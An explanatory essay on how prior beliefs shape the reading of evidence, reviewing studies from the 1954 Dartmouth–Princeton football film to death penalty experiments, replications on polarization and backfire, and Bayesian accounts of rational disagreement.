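# How prior narratives shape the reading of evidence, and why intelligent people draw opposite conclusions from the same data

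## What it means to read evidence through a story

People usually come to new evidence with an account of how the matter works, and that account affects what they take the evidence to show. Psychologists have studied this effect since at least the 1950s. In its most puzzling form, two informed people look at the same data and end up further apart than they started. Bias explains part of this, but sound reasoning also produces lasting disagreement when people begin from different beliefs. Much of the research concerns which of the two is operating in a given case.

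One of the earliest studies concerns a football game. On 23 November 1951 Dartmouth College played at Princeton, which had won every game that season. Princeton's star, Dick Kazmaier, left in the second quarter with a broken nose, and in the third a Dartmouth player left with a broken leg. Princeton won, and the referees penalized Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25. Within days the student newspapers were printing incompatible accounts. Princeton's paper mostly blamed Dartmouth and described a deliberate attempt to cripple Kazmaier. Dartmouth's paper replied that Kazmaier's injury was ordinary and that Princeton's coach had used it to send his players out for revenge.

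Two psychologists, one at each college, studied the quarrel in *They Saw a Game* (Hastorf and Cantril, 1954). They showed students on both campuses the same film of the game and had them mark every infraction they saw. The average counts were as follows.

| Viewers | Fouls by Dartmouth | Fouls by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 49 Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

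The groups agreed almost exactly about Princeton's fouls but disagreed about both the number and the severity of Dartmouth's. Princeton students rated about two Dartmouth fouls "flagrant" for every one they rated "mild", while Dartmouth students split them evenly between the two ratings.

These counts do not show which students were wrong. The Princeton students may have seen fouls that never happened, the Dartmouth students may have overlooked real ones, or both may be true. The penalty yardage looks closer to the Princeton count, but yardage does not measure the number of fouls, referees make mistakes, and Hastorf and Cantril had no neutral viewers for comparison. They said they were not judging who was to blame.

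Later work has supported the basic result and narrowed it. Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, argued that the 1954 method could not support later writers' claims about eyewitnesses, and ran a more tightly controlled version. They showed English and Scottish students 25 clips from an England–Scotland soccer match, with equal numbers of offences by each side and the referee's decisions left out, according to the description in *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons*. The students still favoured their own team without knowing it. Huff, Papenmeier and colleagues (2017), in *Fandom Biases Retrospective Judgments Not Perception*, tracked fans' eye movements and how they divided the action into events during a live broadcast of the 2013 Champions League final. They found that fans favoured their own team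 in their judgments afterwards, but found no such bias in perception. The fans seem to have seen much the same game and judged it differently, so it is probably too strong to say that "they saw a different game".

### Belief and wish

Each campus had a narrative, a causal story about what happened or will happen and why, which people hold before they see the evidence. A prior is the probability a person gives one claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. One narrative can set many priors. A student who believes Dartmouth came to injure Kazmaier will start out suspicious of every late tackle in the film.

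Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, judge and recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered, usually without awareness, by what one would like to be true. People often confuse the two because beliefs and wishes so often agree, but they can conflict. A patient who is convinced that a lump is cancer and reads each ambiguous test as more bad news shows confirmation bias that isn't driven by a wish. Another patient who also expects cancer, but looks for flaws in the scan because the result is unbearable, is engaging in motivated reasoning that works against the belief.

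The football study cannot separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of belief. The Cultural Cognition Project (2014), a research group that studies how values shape beliefs about facts, describes it as a classic demonstration of motivated cognition, and loyalty surely played a part. But the Princeton students also believed that Dartmouth had played dirty, and nearly nine in ten of those who answered the questionnaire thought Dartmouth had started it. That belief alone might have produced the same counts.

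Somewhat better evidence for the wish comes from an experiment that *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a former researcher on cognitive bias, recounts. Dawson and colleagues (2002) gave people a logic puzzle in which the solver must test a rule by looking for cases that would break it. Few people normally do this. About 15% looked for the rule-breaking cases in the comparison condition, against about 50% when the rule implied that they themselves might die early. An unwelcome conclusion made them better logicians. (They may also have thought an early death improbable, so even here the separation is not perfectly clean.)

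### How far evidence should move people

To call a reading of evidence biased, one needs some idea of what an unbiased reading would be. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence favours the claim when this ratio is above 1 and counts against it when the ratio is below 1.

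In an invented example, Ann, at Princeton, thinks there is an 80% chance that Dartmouth's coaches told their players to go after Kazmaier. Ben, at Dartmouth, puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a stadium worker with no stake in the matter reports overhearing such an instruction. Ann and Ben agree that a report like this is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

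- Ann: 4/1 × 3 = 12/1, or about 92%.
- Ben: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or about 43%.

Both moved towards the claim by the same factor. Ann is now nearly certain it is true, while Ben still thinks it is probably false. Neither mishandled the report, though someone who saw only their final opinions might well accuse one of them of ignoring the evidence.

Ann's odds were 16 times Ben's before the report and still are after it, because evidence that both people weigh alike cannot change that ratio. Such evidence can still bring their probabilities closer together. After four more independent reports of the same strength, Ann is at 99.9% and Ben at 98.4%. The gap in percentage points can also widen for a while if both start doubtful. A likelihood ratio of 10 lifts one person from 10% to 53% and another from 1% to 9%. But two people who agree on the likelihood ratio cannot move in opposite directions.

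This is why polarization is surprising. Two parties see the same evidence and move further apart, and the most surprising case is when one becomes more confident and the other less. Ben would become more doubtful only if he put the likelihood ratio below 1. He might have a good reason, since rational readers can disagree about what evidence means as well as about where they started. Or he might be counting his prior twice, once as his starting point and again as grounds for marking down a report he had no independent reason to distrust, and an observer could not tell the difference from the arithmetic.

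### Five points where a story can act

Frimer (2017) describes confirmation bias as three processes working together: what people expose themselves to, how they interpret it and what they remember. The essay on AI risk theory adds the initial choice of frame and the influence of other people throughout.

Before weighing evidence, a person has to decide what it is about and which explanations to consider. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011), a Cultural Cognition Project experiment, varied what people believed they were watching. Everyone saw the same video of a demonstration. Half believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and half believed it showed a protest outside a campus recruitment facility against the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members. Viewers with opposing cultural outlooks disagreed sharply about whether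 the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. So did viewers who shared an outlook but had heard different accounts of the protest. This is stronger evidence than the football film because the researchers changed the story while keeping the footage the same.

Frames also shape arguments that involve no footage. The essay compares two 2022 estimates of the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for disaster, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5% (10% in a 2023 update). Nate Soares, a researcher who expects disaster by default, instead listed conditions that must all hold for things to go well if human-level AI arrives soon, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. The choice of layout can make a large difference even when none of the inputs is extreme. To illustrate with numbers that are neither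 man's, six steps towards disaster at 60% each give a 5% chance of disaster, while three conditions for success at 45% each give a 91% chance of disaster. The frame may not have driven either man's conclusion, since each may have picked the layout that suited what he already thought, and the essay gives no measurement of how much framing affects this kind of reasoning.

**Selecting evidence.** The measurements are much better here. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, a person reports an attitude or makes a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract, and then chooses what to read from a list of article titles, half supporting the person's view and half opposing it. The average preference for supporting material was 0.36 standard deviations, which converts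 to an odds ratio of 1.92. At that ratio, someone choosing between one article of each kind would pick the supporting one about 66% of the time. On the brighter side, Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau, people are willing to seek out the opposing view close to one time in three.

The preference varied widely around this average. It was 0.51 on issues tied to people's values and 0.24 on other issues. It was weaker among people confident in their view (0.23) than among the unsure (0.45), which does not fit the usual picture of the dogmatist very well. However, the few samples high in closed-mindedness did show a strong preference. The preference reversed, to −0.39, when the opposing material was more useful for the task at hand, such as preparing for a debate. This figure rests on only 11 samples, but it suggests that people can look for contrary evidence when they have a use for it.

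Most of the samples were university students in laboratories. Hart and colleagues measured only what people chose, and excluded studies of how people interpreted what they read. The 1.92 therefore doesn't measure how much anyone's belief is inflated. Someone who reads two articles that support their view for each one that opposes it, and allows for the imbalance, won't necessarily end up wrong.

People also tend to judge evidence as stronger when it supports their side, which psychologists call biased assimilation. For example, which team people support may affect whether they see a tackle on film as a foul.

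People partly reconstruct memories from what they expect. Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith (2005) cite an experiment in which people who had briefly visited an office later "remembered" typical office objects that had not been there. They had no reason to want those objects there, so the errors came from expectation rather than desire. Memory favors congenial arguments less strongly than people's selection of information does. Hart and colleagues report an earlier pooled estimate of 0.23 for the memory bias and add that flaws in the older studies inflated it. Sometimes the bias disappears or reverses, and people remember the opposing argument best. This is less reassuring if they remember the most irritating opposing argument rather than the strongest.

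Nobody can check everything, so people rely on experts, and they judge expertise partly by whether the expert seems to get things right. On a disputed question, that partly means whether the expert agrees with them. The essay cites a meta-analysis in which a source's credibility explained 6.5% of the variation in how people rated evidence. Surveys put the figure at about 25%, but some of that reflects agreement rather than trust, because people like sources who agree with them. Trust also causes double-counting. If Ben adopts Ann's opinion and Carl then hears it from both of them, Carl may count it as two independent opinions.

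### Why a story is needed at all

Readers still need a story to make sense of evidence. Hastorf and Cantril gave the example of a football spectator who does not know the rules. He sees men running and falling over, but cannot pick out a foul, let alone count fouls. Without what people bring to the occasion, they wrote, the happenings around us "would be meaningless occurrences". They were right about that, but they also denied that there was any single game "out there" to observe, which is hard to square with two hostile campuses agreeing on Princeton's fouls to within a fraction of one. *The people's game*, a review of research on football fans, treats loyalty to a team as a shifted prior, and notes that such shortcuts can be adaptive because they take less effort than considering all the available information.

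Applying Bayes' rule also requires a story. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false, so somebody has to imagine both worlds. For a coin or a blood test, past frequencies provide most of the information needed, but for larger questions they don't. The essay's example is the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to set out how its model Claude should behave. To weigh it as evidence, a person has to estimate how much more probable such a document is if AI will turn out well for humanity than if it won't. The essay calls any such estimate a wild guess, and whatever estimate a person gives will come from a causal story about how AI companies behave.

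One sign that a story is misleading someone is that they no longer let evidence count against it. After the Princeton students had watched the film, it was sent to a group of Dartmouth alumni in the Midwest. One of them previewed it and could not find the infractions he had heard about. Rather than conclude that the reports were exaggerated or that he was missing something on the screen, he wired the college that an important part had been cut and asked it to "possibly air mail missing part". His guess was not absurd, since a film of a game follows the ball and leaves out much of the action. But the Princeton students had watched the same film and counted, on average, nearly ten fouls by Dartmouth.

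## The death penalty experiment

Hastorf and Cantril did not control the game they studied, which is partly why nobody could say which campus had misread it. Researchers who write the evidence themselves can give both sides the same material and know exactly what is in it. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) did this in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, using evidence on whether the death penalty deters murder. They reported that students on both sides became more convinced of their existing views after reading the same mixed evidence. The study became a standard citation for the claim that evidence can push people's opinions further apart, but about half of what it reported has held up.

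*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, by the political scientists Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, sets out the original procedure and figures alongside an exact replication. Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the death penalty deterred murder.

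The researchers also varied which method supported deterrence. For some students, the study over time supported it and the comparison of neighbouring states opposed it, while other students read the reverse. A preference for one method therefore could not explain why supporters and opponents disagreed about which study was better.

For each study, the students first read a card that gave only the result, and reported on a scale from −8 to 8 how much it had changed their views. Then they read how the researchers had done the study and what critics had said about it. They rated how well done and convincing the study was, wrote a short explanation, and reported again how their views had changed.

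The updated materials that Guess and Coppock used compare ten pairs of neighbouring states, and in eight of them the state with the death penalty has the higher murder rate. Critics complain that a different ten pairs might have shown the opposite. The researchers reply with a second set of ten pairs, seven of which show the same pattern. A reader can fairly object that ten pairs is a small sample or be impressed that the result came out twice.

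Supporters of capital punishment rated how convincing the studies were, giving an average of 1.4 to the one that found deterrence and −1.8 to the one that found none. Opponents gave the first −2.1 and the second 0.1. Opponents did not find the study on their own side very convincing, but they rated the other far lower. Ratings of how well the researchers had done each study followed the same pattern.

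The students reported these average changes in their support for capital punishment:

| What they had just read | 24 supporters | 24 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result only: it deters murder | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Result only: it does not | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism of the study finding that it deters | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism of the study finding that it does not | +0.7 | −0.8 |

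After reading only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty shifted their views in the direction of that result. After reading the study's details and criticism of it, supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed, whichever study they had read. The divergence seems to have started when the students learned more about the studies, which is uncomfortable because careful readers are supposed to ask for details and criticism.

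### Lopsided scrutiny

Lord and his colleagues suspected that the students had accepted the study that supported their view at face value and looked for faults in the one that opposed it. Edwards and Smith, in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), tested this by timing people as they read. They gave 54 University of Michigan students fourteen very short arguments, one for each side of seven issues. One was that the death penalty should stay because executing a murderer ensures that he will never commit another crime. They told the students to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise, and warned them twice that this was different from agreeing with it.

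The warning did not help much. On five of the seven issues, students rated the unwelcome argument about half as strong as the welcome one. Students took about 12 seconds on average to read an argument. They spent longer on the unwelcome argument on all seven issues, although on two of them the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Those two issues, the execution of murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol, were also the ones students said they knew least about.

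To find out what students did with the extra time, Edwards and Smith ran a second experiment. They gave 85 Brown University students an argument against the death penalty and had them list whatever came to mind. All of them had scored near the average on a test of facts about capital punishment. Students who favoured the death penalty listed 5.21 thoughts on average, and those who opposed it listed 3.45. About four of the supporters' thoughts were attempts to refute the argument, compared with about one of the opponents'.

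These counts help rule out the simpler explanation that people just know more arguments for their own side. If that were the reason, what they recall would favour their side, but they should recall about as much when they agree with an argument as when they don't. Edwards and Smith propose that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, the reader rates it without searching further, but if it clashes with them, the reader goes on to search memory for something wrong with it.

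A reader who does this can be hard to argue with, because the faults he finds are often real. A supporter of capital punishment who objects that ten pairs of states is a small sample is right, but he probably would not have raised the objection if the study had found that executions deter murder. To detect his bias, one would have to examine which faults he overlooked in the studies he liked, because his objections may all be accurate.

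Edwards and Smith do not think that all of this is irrational, because an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain a mistake. It is harder to defend the way students sometimes listed the same objection twice in different words. One student, rejecting the claim that gay couples should not adopt, wrote that gay couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much "monitoring and monetary support". Repetition was most common when students felt strongly about the issue and disliked the argument they were reading. If students judged an argument's weakness by how many objections they had listed, some of them were counting the same objection twice.

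Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, thought one-line arguments like these were too tame to show the full effect. They took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real advocates, including the National Rifle Association and the political parties, and showed them to 126 students in one experiment and 136 in another. They told the students to set their feelings aside and said they would later have to explain the controversy to other students. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger and argued against the others. The effect was clearest in those who felt most strongly and those who knew most about politics. Taber and Lodge think knowledgeable people show it more because they have more facts and arguments to use against the other side. They also think people mostly try to be fair but don't notice how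 much their priors affect their judgment.

### The finding that replicated

The biased assimilation in the students' ratings has replicated very well. In 2014 Guess and Coppock gave 118 people online the same mixed evidence in the same format, with mainly the dates and figures updated. The table below shows the gap between how convincing people found the study that supported their view and how convincing they found the one that opposed it.

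| | Supporters of capital punishment | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford students, 1979 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Online participants, 2014 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

The effect also appears on other topics. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found substantial biased assimilation across four studies and two controversial issues. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants, in which people judged otherwise identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. The average correlation between a person's politics and their judgment was 0.245, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is moderate by the usual conventions. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) as for conservatives (0.255).

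The name implies slightly more than these studies measured. They show that people rate unwelcome evidence as worse, but as Guess and Coppock point out, someone can call a study poor and still move a little towards its conclusion. Whether the evidence changes people's beliefs, and in which direction, has to be measured separately.

### The finding that did not

The evidence that the two sides moved apart is much weaker. Lord and his colleagues asked the students how much their attitudes had changed, rather than comparing their attitudes before and after the experiment. It isn't clear that people can answer this accurately. A student who has just written out the flaws in an unwelcome study may feel surer of her position and report a shift, even though she would describe her view of the death penalty the same way she did a month earlier.

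Miller and colleagues found the same polarization as in 1979 when supporters and opponents of capital punishment reported how their own attitudes had changed, but not when they compared participants' attitudes before and after. Taber and Lodge, who believe in polarization, concede that many attempts to find it by this more direct method had failed.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that polarization, a move from a moderate position to a more extreme one, was "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. They distinguished it from what happens when people begin neutral and form a moderate opinion. These people also move away from the centre, but they had no earlier position for the evidence to harden.

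Guess and Coppock object to the 1979 procedure's lack of a control group as well as to its choice of measure. Every student read one study on each side, so there is no way to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of, say, an hour of thinking about executions. Their own 118 readers of mixed evidence did report polarization. Supporters said they had moved 2.58 points towards capital punishment and opponents 3.06 points away from it, nearly twice the changes that the Stanford students reported, though the online sliders may have encouraged bigger numbers than pen and paper. So even this part of the 1979 result replicates if one repeats the 1979 procedure.

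They therefore placed the replication inside a larger experiment with nearly 700 people. Each person read two randomly assigned reports, which could support deterrence, contradict it or do neither. No group moved away from the evidence. After adjusting for prior beliefs, each report that supported deterrence raised liberals' belief in it by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and each report that contradicted it lowered their belief by 0.18. Among conservatives, each supporting report raised belief by 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and each contradicting report lowered it by 0.50.

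Two groups can still polarize even if neither moves away from any single piece of evidence. In the first two rows of the 1979 results, supporters moved up 1.3 for one result and down 0.7 for the other, a net gain of 0.6. Opponents moved up 0.4 and down 0.9, a net loss of 0.5. Both groups moved in the direction of each result, but they ended up about a point further apart because each gave more weight to the result it liked. Biased assimilation and a balanced set of evidence are enough to produce this kind of polarization.

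Guess and Coppock's figures do not show this pattern of polarization either. Adding the effects of one report on each side gives liberals a net rise of 0.12 in their belief in deterrence, and conservatives, who started with a stronger belief, a net fall of 0.39. On these numbers, a mixed pair of reports would bring the two groups closer together, though the exact sizes of the effects are unreliable because the comparison included only 121 conservatives.

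Guess and Coppock's two other experiments had similar results. In one, about 1,200 people watched videos arguing for or against a higher minimum wage and then said what the minimum wage should be. Videos against a raise lowered the figure Democrats chose by about $1.38, and videos in favour raised the figure Republicans chose by about 80 cents. The other gave about 2,100 people evidence about gun control. Among the many subgroups they examined, one did seem to move away from the evidence. It was made up of people who said gun control mattered little to them, whom one would expect to be the least likely to resist the evidence. The effect was weak and did not survive a correction for the number of tests.

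In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), Coppock drew on 20 survey experiments and found no group, defined by demographics or prior attitude, whose views moved in the opposite direction from the information it received. The average effect was a small 0.21 standard deviations, and no effect Coppock measured was large enough to turn a committed Democrat into a committed Republican. Most of the changes lasted at least ten days.

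Taber and Lodge are the main dissenters. They argue that earlier studies missed polarization because the arguments were too bland, and because a person who starts at the end of a single rating scale has no room to become more extreme. They used fiercer arguments, measured attitudes before and after with a six-question scale, and found that people with the strongest views and the most political knowledge did become more extreme. Their criticism of the older studies is reasonable, and their result is some evidence of polarization. But all their participants read arguments between the two measurements, so they also lacked a control group to show how far attitudes drift without any. Coppock tested whether calm surveys hide the effect. Some participants were randomly assigned to a contentious setting before they saw the information, and their attitudes also moved in the direction it supported.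 A survey can only be so contentious, though, and people may respond worse to evidence when arguing with a relative.

Claims about a "backfire effect," in which correcting a false claim makes people believe it more firmly, have the same problem. Backfire is a stronger claim than polarization, and it caught on with journalists and fact-checkers because it implied that correcting an error could be worse than leaving it alone. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants. They chose polarized issues on which backfire seemed most likely, but found no correction that reliably produced it.

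### Who moves towards the evidence

Even if most people move their beliefs towards the evidence, one political side might move less than the other. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, and have often chosen measures that suited their own answer. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, tried to avoid this problem with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to locate or settle their disagreement. Some of the team had argued that conservatives are more rigid, some that both sides are equally rigid, and some that extremists of either kind are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

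The two studies had 6,181 participants in total. Each participant rated the accuracy of several political claims from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting each claim, and rated it again. The claims came in matched pairs, and each participant saw one claim from each pair, chosen at random. In one pair, the first claim was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and the second was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Depending on the topic, 54% to 68% of participants moved their ratings towards the evidence, and 11% to 25% moved them away from it.

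The second range may reflect noise rather than backfire. People who rate the same claim twice on a 100-point scale often land a few points lower the second time for no particular reason, and without a group that saw no evidence, we cannot tell how much of the movement was random. The same doubt applies to the majority, some of whom may have raised their ratings because the exercise plainly invited them to.

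People's politics predicted very little about how far they moved towards the evidence. On a scale of change from −100 to 100, liberals moved 20.4 points on average in the first study and conservatives 17.7. In the second study, the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. Extremists on both sides moved slightly less than moderates. A person one standard deviation more conservative or more extreme than average moved at most about 1.5 points less.

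The collaborators agreed on the size and direction of these effects and concluded that differences this small were of questionable practical use. They also expected other researchers to interpret the same numbers differently. Believers in conservative rigidity would probably see reasonably strong support for their view because the small difference appeared in both studies, and believers in symmetry would see reasonably strong support for theirs because the difference was close to zero. Both readings are consistent with the data. The team had chosen not to set in advance how large an effect would count, because its members did not think the literature offered a clear benchmark, so readers can still judge whether the effect is large enough by what they already believed.

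### Considering the opposite

If the problem is that people scrutinize unwelcome studies more closely than welcome ones, telling them to be objective may not help much, because they can feel objective while doing it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this idea with the capital punishment materials. They asked some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to check at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result.

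Students told to consider the opposite result judged the two studies more evenly, while the appeal to fairness did little. The same instruction also worked better in a parallel experiment where people tested their impressions of someone's personality, a task in which they tend to ask questions that fit what they already suspect. In both experiments, materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent, without telling anyone to think about it, also reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness.

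It makes sense that the more specific instruction worked better. A student who dislikes the finding about neighbouring states can sincerely report that he examined it fairly and found the sample too small. If he has to imagine the same ten pairs supporting his own side, he may notice that he would have accepted the sample. The exercise doesn't require him to give up his prior or rate every study equally. He can still conclude that ten pairs is too few, as long as he applies that standard to both results.

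The two experiments had 150 participants in total, which is not many for a remedy that is now so widely recommended. Some of the later support for considering the opposite comes from quite different tasks. For example, it also weakens anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it. This makes it more plausible that the technique has a general effect, but it does not replicate the death penalty result. The students in 1984 also had an experimenter to prompt them. Outside the laboratory, readers have to think of considering the opposite themselves, and they are least likely to do so when a study has just confirmed what they believed.

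## When opposite conclusions are rational

Two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. They read the same test result, high cholesterol, and each becomes more confident in their original diagnosis. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) uses this case to challenge a common view among psychologists that only bad reasoning can make people polarize.

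If high cholesterol simply pointed to one of the two diseases, doctors who agreed on the likelihood ratio would have to move in the same direction. But suppose the result also depends on blood sugar, and high cholesterol is most probable in a patient who has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar. The doctors can agree about all of this and still disagree about the patient's blood sugar. A doctor who thinks it is low will take the result as evidence for disease 1, and one who thinks it is high will take it as evidence for disease 2.

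In a simpler example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One believes Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

Jern and colleagues worked out when this can happen by considering different ways in which a claim, a piece of evidence and one further factor might be connected. They assumed that the two people agreed on every connection and differed only in their starting beliefs. If those starting beliefs affect what evidence they expect only through the claim itself, the two people must move in the same direction. If the further factor has its own influence on the evidence, as blood sugar does on cholesterol, they can move in opposite directions. Any of these arrangements that allows people to move apart also allows them to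 move towards each other, and vice versa, although psychologists had tended to say that only moving together could be rational.

Divergence of this kind can occur without carefully chosen probabilities. When Jern and colleagues ran simulations with random probabilities, the two reasoners diverged in about 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the arrangement. The probabilities in real disputes aren't random, so these figures don't measure how often rational divergence happens in practice.

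They also tested whether people reason this way, using four invented diseases that fall into two classes. In their illustration, a doctor gives the two diseases in the first class probabilities of 40% and 25%, for a total of 65%, and the two in the second class 30% and 5%. One test then points to the 40% disease and another to the 5% disease. Each test identifies the right disease 70% of the time. The two results can't both be right, and the one that points to the 5% disease is more likely to be wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first class rises to 82%. A doctor with the opposite starting beliefs would reach 82% for the other class after seeing the same two results.

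The 417 participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, and judged again after two conflicting test results. Of those whose results should have made them surer, 43% became surer, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only the class of disease. Of those whose results should have made them less sure, 63% became less sure, compared with 39% of the control group. These figures come from participants whom the researchers had reminded that the tests couldn't both be accurate. Without the reminder, the differences were in the same direction, but people who should have become surer most often became less sure.

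So people's starting beliefs affected their response to conflicting evidence roughly as they should under Bayes' rule, although many people got it wrong. Since nobody has a stake in an invented disease, wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. The experiment is weaker evidence about people who do have a stake.

### A source that two people trust differently

In public disputes, people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they disagree about how reliable its source is. The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this point in his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). Someone who hears a surprising report can change her mind about the event or lower her opinion of the reporter.

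Suppose a commentator says a claim is true. A sound commentator would say so 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A slanted one would say so 20% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that the claim is true and a 90% chance that the commentator is sound. Ben puts these chances at 40% and 10%.

To find her likelihood ratio, Ann has to allow for both kinds of commentator:

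- If the claim is true, the chance of hearing this statement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.
- If the claim is false, it is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

Her likelihood ratio is 0.74/0.26, or 2.85. Ben does the same sum with the weights swapped and gets 0.26/0.74, or 0.35.

The statement also changes how much Ann and Ben trust the commentator. By Ann's figures, a sound commentator had a 56% chance of making it (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and a slanted one had a 44% chance, so she trusts him a little more than before. Ben trusts him a little less.

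| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true, before | 60% | 40% |
| Commentator is sound, before | 90% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.85 | 0.35 |
| Claim is true, after | 81% | 19% |
| Commentator is sound, after | 92% | 8% |

They began 20 percentage points apart and are now 62 points apart, though neither has made a mistake. Both were also open to changing their minds. If the commentator had called the claim false, Ann would have dropped to 35% and Ben would have risen to 65%.

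The example makes the strong assumption that slanted commentators are wrong more often than they are right. Many partisans will instead make the same statement whether or not it is true. If a slanted commentator makes it 80% of the time either way, Ann goes to 82% and Ben goes from 40% to 42%. The gap between them still doubles, but both move toward the evidence. Ben would move away from it only if he took the commentator's statement as a reason to believe the opposite. Few people think this way about most of their sources, which may be one reason Coppock's survey experiments found no group that moved away from the evidence.

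### Counting one report twice

Suppose Ben thinks about the statement again that evening. He now gives the claim 19% and the commentator 8%. It seems to him that such an unreliable man saying such an improbable thing is a further reason to doubt both. If he repeats the calculation from these figures, he ends up at 7% for the claim and 4% for the commentator. But the commentator spoke only once, and Ben had already taken the statement into account.

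This is worse than hearing the commentator make a second, independent statement, which would have taken Ben only to 10%. After the first statement, his two beliefs depend on each other, so if he learned that the claim was true, he would have to raise the chance that the commentator is sound from 8% to 31%. Because he treats the two figures as separate, he loses that connection and some of his reason to reconsider.

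Lord and his colleagues thought their students had made an error of this sort in the 1979 death penalty experiment. They accepted that people can reasonably suspect a study with a surprising result, but objected to using that suspicion to strengthen the belief it came from. Jern and colleagues reply that this can be correct. The doctor in their illustration doubts the test for the rare disease because of his prior, and then rightly becomes surer of that prior. If he forgets that the doubtful test might still be accurate and disregards it completely, he reaches 90% instead of the correct 82%.

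Thomas Kelly, a philosopher, defended another part of the students' behaviour in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). A dogmatist ignores evidence against his view because he assumes it must be misleading. The students examined the evidence against their views more closely than the evidence they liked. If this turns up a real flaw, or another explanation for the result, they should give the study less weight. I think the defence weakens once a reader knows that she has checked only one of two studies. If she found three flaws in that one, she should expect the other to have some too.

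Ann can't expect in advance that the commentator will make her surer, because the two things he might say balance out at 60%. But people can often predict which way their views will drift, for example when they move to a town where everyone votes the same way. Kevin Dorst, also a philosopher, argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that this predictable drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that people can't be sure how they ought to respond to it. Someone who looks for a flaw in an argument and finds one knows it is there. If she finds nothing, there may be no flaw, or she may have missed it. Looking for flaws mainly in one side's arguments can therefore push her in a predictable direction, even if each search is sensible. Dorst's argument requires giving up the usual assumption that rational people know exactly what their evidence supports, and philosophers disagree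 about whether to do so.

Ann and Ben could settle their dispute about the commentator by checking his past claims against what happened. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports an experiment in which people at first favoured information from their own side but learned to trust credible sources from either party when they received outside feedback. They learned less well when the sources' reliability was more uncertain. Many disputes last because nobody gets this kind of feedback.

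### Trapped priors

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has suggested that some beliefs, which he calls "trapped priors", become so strong that no ordinary evidence can shift them. His main example is a phobia of dogs. People's perceptions combine what reaches their senses with what they expect. A man terrified of dogs meets a friendly one, but his expectation is so strong that he experiences the meeting as frightening. He then counts this experience as more evidence that dogs are frightening. He makes the same error as Ben, but it happens in perception, where he has no chance to notice it.

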